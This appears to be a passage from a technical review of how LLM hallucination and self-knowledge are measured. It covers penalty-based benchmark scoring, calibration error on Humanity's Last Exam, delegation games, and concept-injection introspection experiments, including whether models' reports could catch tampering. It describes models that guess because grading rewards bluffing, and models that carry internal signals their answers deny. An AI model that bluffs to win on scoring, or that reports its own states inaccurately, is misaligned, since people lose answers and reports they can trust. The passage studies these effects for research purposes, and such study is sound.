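Most tests reward a model for setting its threshold as low as possible. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of grading for much of the bluffing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is therefore worth making. A model that abstains will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses, and developers who train and select models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

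They propose to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, not just to add separate tests for hallucination, and to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the instructions. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k), the break-even confidence. The break-even confidence is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. A test designer who wants a model to answer only above a confidence of t should set the penalty to t/(1 − t).

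AA-Omniscience adopts half of this proposal. Its net score uses a penalty of 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident, but the prompt states only that declining is better than being wrong, not how large the penalty is. In the example, the odds that the model knows the answer at a signal of x are e^(x − 0.5), so the threshold of −0.23 corresponds to a confidence of 32%, the right cutoff for a penalty of about 0.5. The threshold of 1.23 corresponds to 68%, the right cutoff for a penalty of about 2. Both penalties are sensible readings of the prompt, so part of the gap between Gemini and Claude could come from different assumptions about the size of the penalty.

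The size of the penalty is debatable. With a penalty of 1, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 models in 2025, because only three scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could use a penalty of 0.5, which would lower the break-even confidence to 33%. Declining every question is now a poor strategy, because the best models score around 50.

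Stated penalties also can't improve a model's signal. They only help the model set a sensible threshold, and only if it can act on its confidence consistently. The small Qwen models in the audit often failed to do this when the stated penalty was 2.

### How to separate self-knowledge from caution

One solution is to ask the declined questions again and require an answer. In the example, the model with the low threshold would get 21% of its declined questions right and 60% of those it chose to answer. The model with the high threshold would get 40% of its declined questions right and 79% of the others. A researcher can use these figures to work out what share of the known and unknown questions each model answered, and both pairs of shares give a d′ of 1.

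Without forced answers, the published results leave d′ very uncertain. The estimates below treat partly right answers as declined and assume the same bell-shaped signals as in the example:

| Share of declined questions the model would get right | d′ of Gemini 4 Carbon | d′ of Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.8 |

If Carbon and Opus could have answered the same share of the questions they declined, Carbon has the better signal. But Carbon declines about twice as many questions, so its share is probably higher. If its share is 50% and Opus's is 10%, Opus has the better signal.

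The results do support the weaker claim that Carbon's signal carries some information. If Carbon declined questions at random, it would be as accurate on the declined questions as on the others. It could then answer about 93% of all the questions correctly, whereas the most accurate model on the leaderboard got only 68% right.

Replies that decline a question can still contain some information about what the model knows. In one example from the grading instructions, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, and the reply counts as not attempted. Requiring a single answer would show which of the two names the model favoured.

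The other solution is to run the test with several stated penalties. The table shows how many of 1,000 questions two models would get right and wrong if both know half the answers and choose the best threshold for each penalty.

| Penalty | Break-even confidence | d′ = 1: right, wrong | d′ = 2: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 500, 500 | 500, 500 |
| 1 | 50% | 346, 154 | 421, 79 |
| 3 | 75% | 137, 27 | 337, 30 |
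| 9 | 90% | 22, 2 | 230, 9 |

At a penalty of 9, both models are right more than 90% of the time when they answer, but the model with the better signal still answers 239 questions, while the other answers 24. Better self-knowledge therefore lets a model answer more questions with the same reliability. If a model answers the same questions at every penalty, it is not using its confidence to decide when to answer, although it may still have information about which of its answers are likely to be right.

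### The calibration error of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, asks for confidence directly. Artificial Analysis uses a newer version called HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. The official prompt requests an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. The exam's calibration error is a root-mean-square version of ECE. Its scoring program sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into groups of about 100, and computes

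calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)² )

This is the square root of the reliability term. Like ECE, it can never be smaller than the difference between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy, so that difference dominates the result when a model is confident and nearly always wrong. When the exam appeared in early 2025, leading models got fewer than one question in ten right. The table shows what this does to four imaginary models:

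| Stated confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 85% | 10% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 100% on right answers, 80% on wrong ones | 10% | 1.00 | 76% |
| Always 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0% |
| Always 85% | 60% | 0.50 | 25% |

The second model separates its right answers perfectly from its wrong ones, yet it has the worst calibration error. The first and last models both give 85% confidence every time, but the error falls from 75% to 25% because the last model gets more answers right. Calibration error on this exam can therefore improve between model generations without any improvement in self-knowledge.

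Errors this large are not due to chance, since a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an error of about 2 to 4 points on 1,000 answers. But they may exaggerate how overconfident models are on ordinary questions, because the exam's organisers selected questions that leading models got wrong. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models each answer 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and get 900 right. If a researcher keeps only the 100 questions that the first model got wrong, that model's accuracy falls to zero. If the second model also got half of those questions wrong, it appears overconfident by 40 points, even though it is calibrated on the full set. AA-Omniscience has a milder version of this problem, because its makers also used models' results to keep the questions hard.

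Artificial Analysis's HLE-Diamond scores are accuracies, overall and for each half of the test. The confidence scores would allow a more useful analysis, beginning with the AUROC. The 272 questions with an image also provide a natural test of self-knowledge, because models that can't process images receive only the text. Such a model should be much less confident on these questions than on the others, unless the text is enough to answer them.

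### Delegating to a teammate

In the Delegate Game, a model answers each question or passes it to a teammate. For the final version, in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Christopher Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025. The game used 447 science questions from GPQA and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer format, which makes four question sets. The experiment had three stages:

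1. The model answers all the questions, which gives a record of what it gets right.
2. It sees an earlier round of 50 other questions, with its own answers and an indication of whether its teammate got each one right.
3. It plays the game on questions from the first stage.

The teammate's accuracy sets the break-even confidence. If the teammate gets 60% of the questions right, the model should hand over any question that it has less than a 60% chance of answering correctly. This gives the model a definite threshold, which AA-Omniscience does not.

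A model could also do fairly well by handing over questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore measured the correlation between the model's choice to answer and its correctness in the first stage, controlling for visible signs of difficulty. These included the question's subject, length, share of non-letter characters, and answer type, as well as human difficulty ratings for GPQA. For models that return token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

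Many models had a correlation clearly above zero, but the highest was only 0.3, and few models succeeded on all four question sets. With 447 questions, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.05, so 0.3 is far from chance, but its practical value is modest. If a model knows half the answers and keeps half the questions, a correlation of 0.3 means it is right on 65% of the questions it keeps and would be right on 35% of those it hands over. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8.

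Correctness is a rough stand-in for confidence, because a model can be confident and wrong. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also compared the decision to answer with how widely the probability was spread over the options in the first stage. Most of these models showed a significant link on both multiple-choice sets, and the strongest correlation was nearly 0.5. This supports the view that models use an internal signal of confidence. But the signal often seems to fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, since the AUROC of the token probabilities was only between 0.5 and 0.75.

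How readily a model guesses affects these correlations too. OpenAI's models in particular tended not to delegate, and some models held back even when the teammate had a perfect record. If a model can answer half the questions but delegates only 5% of them, the correlation between its delegation decisions and its correctness can't exceed about 0.23, however good its signal is. GPT-5's weak results may therefore reflect a tendency not to delegate more than a lack of self-knowledge. Ackerman also offers this as one explanation.

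Models also used misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than either member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

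Newer models generally had higher correlations, and the trend was significant on three of the four sets. The trend ends with models from August 2025, so it doesn't measure how much better the models of late 2026 are. The controls also don't account for difficulty for language models in general, so they don't settle the own-state claim.

Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman shows the model a question it has answered before, without its earlier answer, and tells it, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. A model that can work out what it would have said should avoid that option. Since any change of wording can alter an answer, Ackerman also measures how often the model changes its answer after a neutral message that the first one was lost, and subtracts that rate from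 the rate in the game.

Many models changed their answers more often than this baseline, but at best about half as much as perfect self-prediction would require. Some could have done so without self-prediction, for example by picking an implausible option or making their choices more random. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies explained. Even these results don't show that the models have special access to their own state, because language models often favour the same answers. Comparing how well each model avoids its own earlier answers with how well it avoids another model's would help settle the question.

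## Detecting planted thoughts: a wider claim of self-knowledge

In the Second Chance Game, a model has to work out what it answered before. In other experiments, researchers alter a model's activations and ask whether it detects anything. These experiments test whether a model can report its internal states, which is a separate ability from telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A model could report every alteration and still state 95% confidence in all its answers, or it could never report an alteration but reliably state higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

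### How to plant a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes an experiment that Anthropic first published in October 2025. It has four steps:

1. Record the activations at one layer after the prompt "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that stands for bread, called a concept vector.
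2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

A trial counts as a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought, and names the right concept. The report also has to come before the concept word, because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting concepts also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

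Weak injections usually went unreported, and very strong ones produced garbled text. In another failure, the reply to an injection of "ocean" was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

### False alarms when injections are rare

By the rule of three, no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3%. That is low enough for an experiment in which injections are common. But suppose someone relies on such reports to catch tampering, and 1% of 10,000 conversations involve any:

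- Of the 100 conversations with tampering, the model reports 20.
- Of the 9,900 without it, the model reports 3%, or 297.

Only 20 of the 317 reports are right, which is 6%. In general, if a share π of occasions involve a real event, h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate,

share of reports that are right = πh / [πh + (1 − π)f]

The table uses a hit rate of 20%.

| Occasions with an injection | Reports that are right, false alarm rate 3% | Reports that are right, false alarm rate 0.1% |
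|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 43% | 96% |
| 1% | 6% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 17% |

The true false alarm rate could be far below 3%. It could even be zero, in which case every report would be right. A hundred trials are too few to distinguish these cases. To be confident that at least half the reports are right when 1% of occasions involve an injection, a researcher needs to show that the false alarm rate is at most 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 control trials without a false alarm.

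The rate also depends on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one. Just 2 of the 50 replies after an injection suggested awareness of the injected concept.

### Choosing the best layer and strength

Lindsey tried many layers and several strengths, and the 20% comes from the best combination. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results inflates the success rate, because luck partly determines which setting does best. If a model's true success rate is 15% at each of ten settings, and a researcher tests 50 different words at each, the highest observed success rate will average about 23%.

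The real inflation is probably smaller than in this example. Luck has less effect on which setting scores highest when the true rates differ greatly, and testing the same words at every setting makes the results correlated. Lindsey found similar results at two strengths, and a reworded prompt at the chosen setting succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Even without selection, 10 successes in 50 trials give an exact 95% confidence interval of 10% to 34%.

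The remedy is to choose the setting on some concepts and measure the success rate on others. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Did I See It or Think It?*, with models that also process images. They used 50 concepts to choose among 35 settings. Gemma-3-27B succeeded on 38% of those concepts and on 33% of 100 new ones. A drop is expected, but one this small could easily be due to chance.

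Selection can't explain the whole effect. If models almost never succeeded at any setting, the best setting would not reach 20% or 33%. Selection also doesn't affect the false alarm rate, because a trial without an injection has no layer or strength to choose.

### Repeated trials of the same concepts

Some concepts are much easier to detect than others, so repeated trials of one concept form a cluster. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues sampled five replies for each of 150 concepts, and 32.1% of the 750 replies were successes. If every concept had the same chance, the model should have named about 128 of them at least once, but it named only 70.

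The 95% interval, 26.0% to 39.2%, is twice as wide as it would be for 750 independent trials, so the effective sample size is only about 190.

### Noticing without naming

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B had 61,575 injection trials but only 30 controls, and Llama 3.1 405B had 26,272 injection trials but only 50 controls. Neither model gave a false alarm.

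| Model | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest rate of correct naming at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

These are shares of coherent replies, so the shares of all trials would be lower. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and correct names came later, after an average of about 43 words for injections at one layer.

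Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. If so, when a model names the concept correctly, the name would come from the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to write the concept's word whether or not it has detected anything. Consistent with this, stopping the injection before the reply began hardly changed detection but made the concept's word much rarer at later layers.

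Gemma-3-27B is a partial exception. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave it the same injections but asked only for the first word that came to mind. It wrote the concept's exact word in 3% of trials, compared with 31% when they asked about injected thoughts, so most of its successes can't be explained by the injection simply making the word more likely. None of the four other models they could compare showed such an advantage. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, reported 61% of injections but named only 3% of the concepts.

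Some of the detections may also come from a tendency to say yes to strange questions. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether a different model had received an injection, and at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself. They therefore concentrated on layers where the two rates differed. Even there, with a strong injection, it said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often about its own injections at those layers, so some detection remains, but less than the headline rate suggests.

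### Signals that the answers deny

A model can also detect an injected concept without its replies showing it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. They read the probability of "yes" directly from the model. With a plain question, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so anyone reading the replies would see only denials.

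The researchers then applied the model's final output step to its earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, an injection raised the probability of "yes" to nearly 100%, and the last layers lowered it again. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the final probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without.

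The results average over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, so any claim about new concepts rests on a sample of nine. In a separate test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a list. With the most favourable prompt, it identified "programming" nearly every time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

The effect of the prompt is hard to interpret. The most accurate of the 24 prompts tested combined a vague question with meaningless filler text. The explanatory document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. Injections also shifted the answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. Part of the effect may therefore come from injections disturbing any answer the model is unsure of.

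### A model trained to report injections

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to report planted thoughts. The first version of the paper used DeepSeek 7B, a small open model, with 40 concepts for training and 20 new ones for testing. At the best of four steering strengths, the trained model reported 19 of the 20 new concepts and correctly named 17, or 85% (Wilson interval 64% to 95%). Across all four strengths, the success rate was 70%.

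There were no false alarms in 60 control trials. But these trials differed only in which concept the researchers assigned and then didn't inject, so they come close to being one trial repeated 60 times.

A later version trained seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, while DeepSeek 7B detected 50.0% and named 38.9%. The training and settings had changed, so this isn't an exact repeat, but it shows that a result from 20 concepts at the best injection strength can differ greatly from the next one.

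The models also learned only a narrow skill. They detected vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but almost none that researchers had computed with methods that gave other directions. Training therefore shows that a model can learn to report a particular kind of alteration, but not that ordinary models do so.

The table compares the false alarms in these studies. The last column assumes that 1% of occasions involve an injection and that the false alarm rate is at its 95% upper bound.

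| Study and model | Injections reported | False alarms | Upper bound on false alarm rate | Reports that are right, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% (with the right name) | 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 6% |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | 54% | 0 of 30 | 9.5% | 5% |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 5% |
| Rivera and Africa, trained DeepSeek 7B | 95% | 0 of 60 | 4.9% | 16% |
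| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B | 45% | 3 of 972 | 0.8% | 36% |

Gemma's three false alarms are better evidence of reliability than zero in 30, because there were many more controls. But the bound holds only for similar prompts. With a reworded prompt and no injection, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures of objects, including "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog.

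### Does the model only detect that something is unusual?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that Lindsey's design can't show whether a model detects that someone has altered its activations or only that its current state is unusual. In an experiment with only normal and injected trials, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone has altered its activations.

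They therefore added trials that push a model towards a concept through prompt text such as "You are obsessed with X", without adding anything to its activations. They ran 500 of these trials per concept, and 250 injection trials per concept at the setting where each model detected injections best.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B at first reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also often labelled the obsession prompts as injections. When the researchers added "manipulation of the prompt" as a third possible answer, neither model reliably told the two kinds of manipulation apart. Llama was near chance and favoured the injection option, while Qwen favoured "no intervention".

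Singh and colleagues also argue that accuracy alone can't establish introspection in a strong sense. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size, and it would often be right without representing the model's own states. But they accept that a model could monitor its states without knowing what caused them. So if a model confuses a prompt with an injection, this shows that its reports aren't specific to injections, but not that it lacks introspection.

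### Evidence from inside the model

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) partly answer the critique in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, although their paper appeared about two months before it. They used 500 concepts to trace how Gemma-3-27B detects injections. A set of internal signals they call gates favours the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many weak signals in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates and allow a "yes".

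Resetting the gates to their normal values cut the model's detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. When told that a concept had been planted, the model could still name it 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%. Detecting and naming therefore seem to rely on largely separate mechanisms, as Lederman and Mahowald had concluded from behaviour alone.

The results also count against the explanation that injections work by moving the activations in a single "yes" direction. In 23% of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, a vector and its exact opposite both triggered detection, which could not happen if that explanation were right.

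This answers the charge that the reports are only a bias, but it doesn't answer Singh and colleagues. Macar and colleagues themselves describe the mechanism as anomaly detection. The two groups disagree mainly about whether anomaly detection should be called introspection. A useful next step would be to check whether an obsession prompt suppresses the same gates as an injection.

Macar and colleagues also found that models may detect more than they report. Removing the internal direction behind refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. If thoughts were planted in only 1% of cases, about 8% of the altered model's reports of a planted thought would be right. Removing the direction makes the ability easier to study, but it doesn't make the reports reliable enough to catch rare events.

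### Controls matched for disruption

Comparing a targeted alteration with a random one can also test the anomaly explanation. In Lindsey's study, random vectors had to be stronger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 reported anything, and even then it reported only 9 of 100. But a random vector usually disrupts a model less than a meaningful one of the same size, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model responds to the concept or to the amount of disruption.

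Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, instead matched the two by their effect on the model's output. The study also included trials with no alteration and a second copy of the model that saw only the visible text. It covered more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters. No model's reports distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones better than chance. In the largest test, which used 11,216 pairs of such runs, the AUROC was 0.5007.

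Information about the alteration was still present in the models. Probes detected the alteration from the activations of two of them, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to report alterations was right on all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials. The ordinary version always gave the same answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower after an alteration (AUROC 0.647).

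This result does not contradict Lindsey's, because Ferrara's models were much smaller and the alterations were not concept vectors. Qwen2.5-7B supplied about two thirds of the pairs in the largest test and almost always said that nothing had changed. The very precise AUROC is therefore mostly evidence that this model doesn't report alterations, not that it tries to detect them and fails. Matching for disruption succeeded for only one model. No model reported alterations more often in altered trials than in unaltered ones, so there were no detections for the matched control to explain.

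Ferrara's smaller tests again show that a promising setting can be misleading. Mistral-7B's d′ was 0.54 after 68 pairs and 0.37 after 74, but 0.02 in the large test of 3,646 pairs.

### Which claims these results bear on

Of the four claims about self-knowledge, these experiments bear most directly on the own-state claim. An outsider who reads only the prompt cannot tell whether a researcher has injected a concept, so a report that depends on the injection must draw on the model's internal state. The model's advantage over an outsider is much clearer here than the small one Kadavath and colleagues found when models predicted their own correctness. The experiments are good evidence that some models' reports can depend on their internal states, although the injected states are artificial and most injections go unreported or unnamed.

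None of the experiments compares the model's confidence with whether its answers are right, so they provide almost no evidence about the other three claims. A wrong answer also doesn't have to involve anything unusual inside the model, so an anomaly detector could miss a learned falsehood, just as sampling agreement does.

The results are more relevant to how researchers should measure confidence. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues and Ferrara both found information in the activations that was missing from the models' yes-or-no answers. Probes that predict whether an answer is correct also often do better than the model's stated confidence. A model may therefore carry information about itself even when it answers that it doesn't, and a test that relies only on its answers can miss that information.
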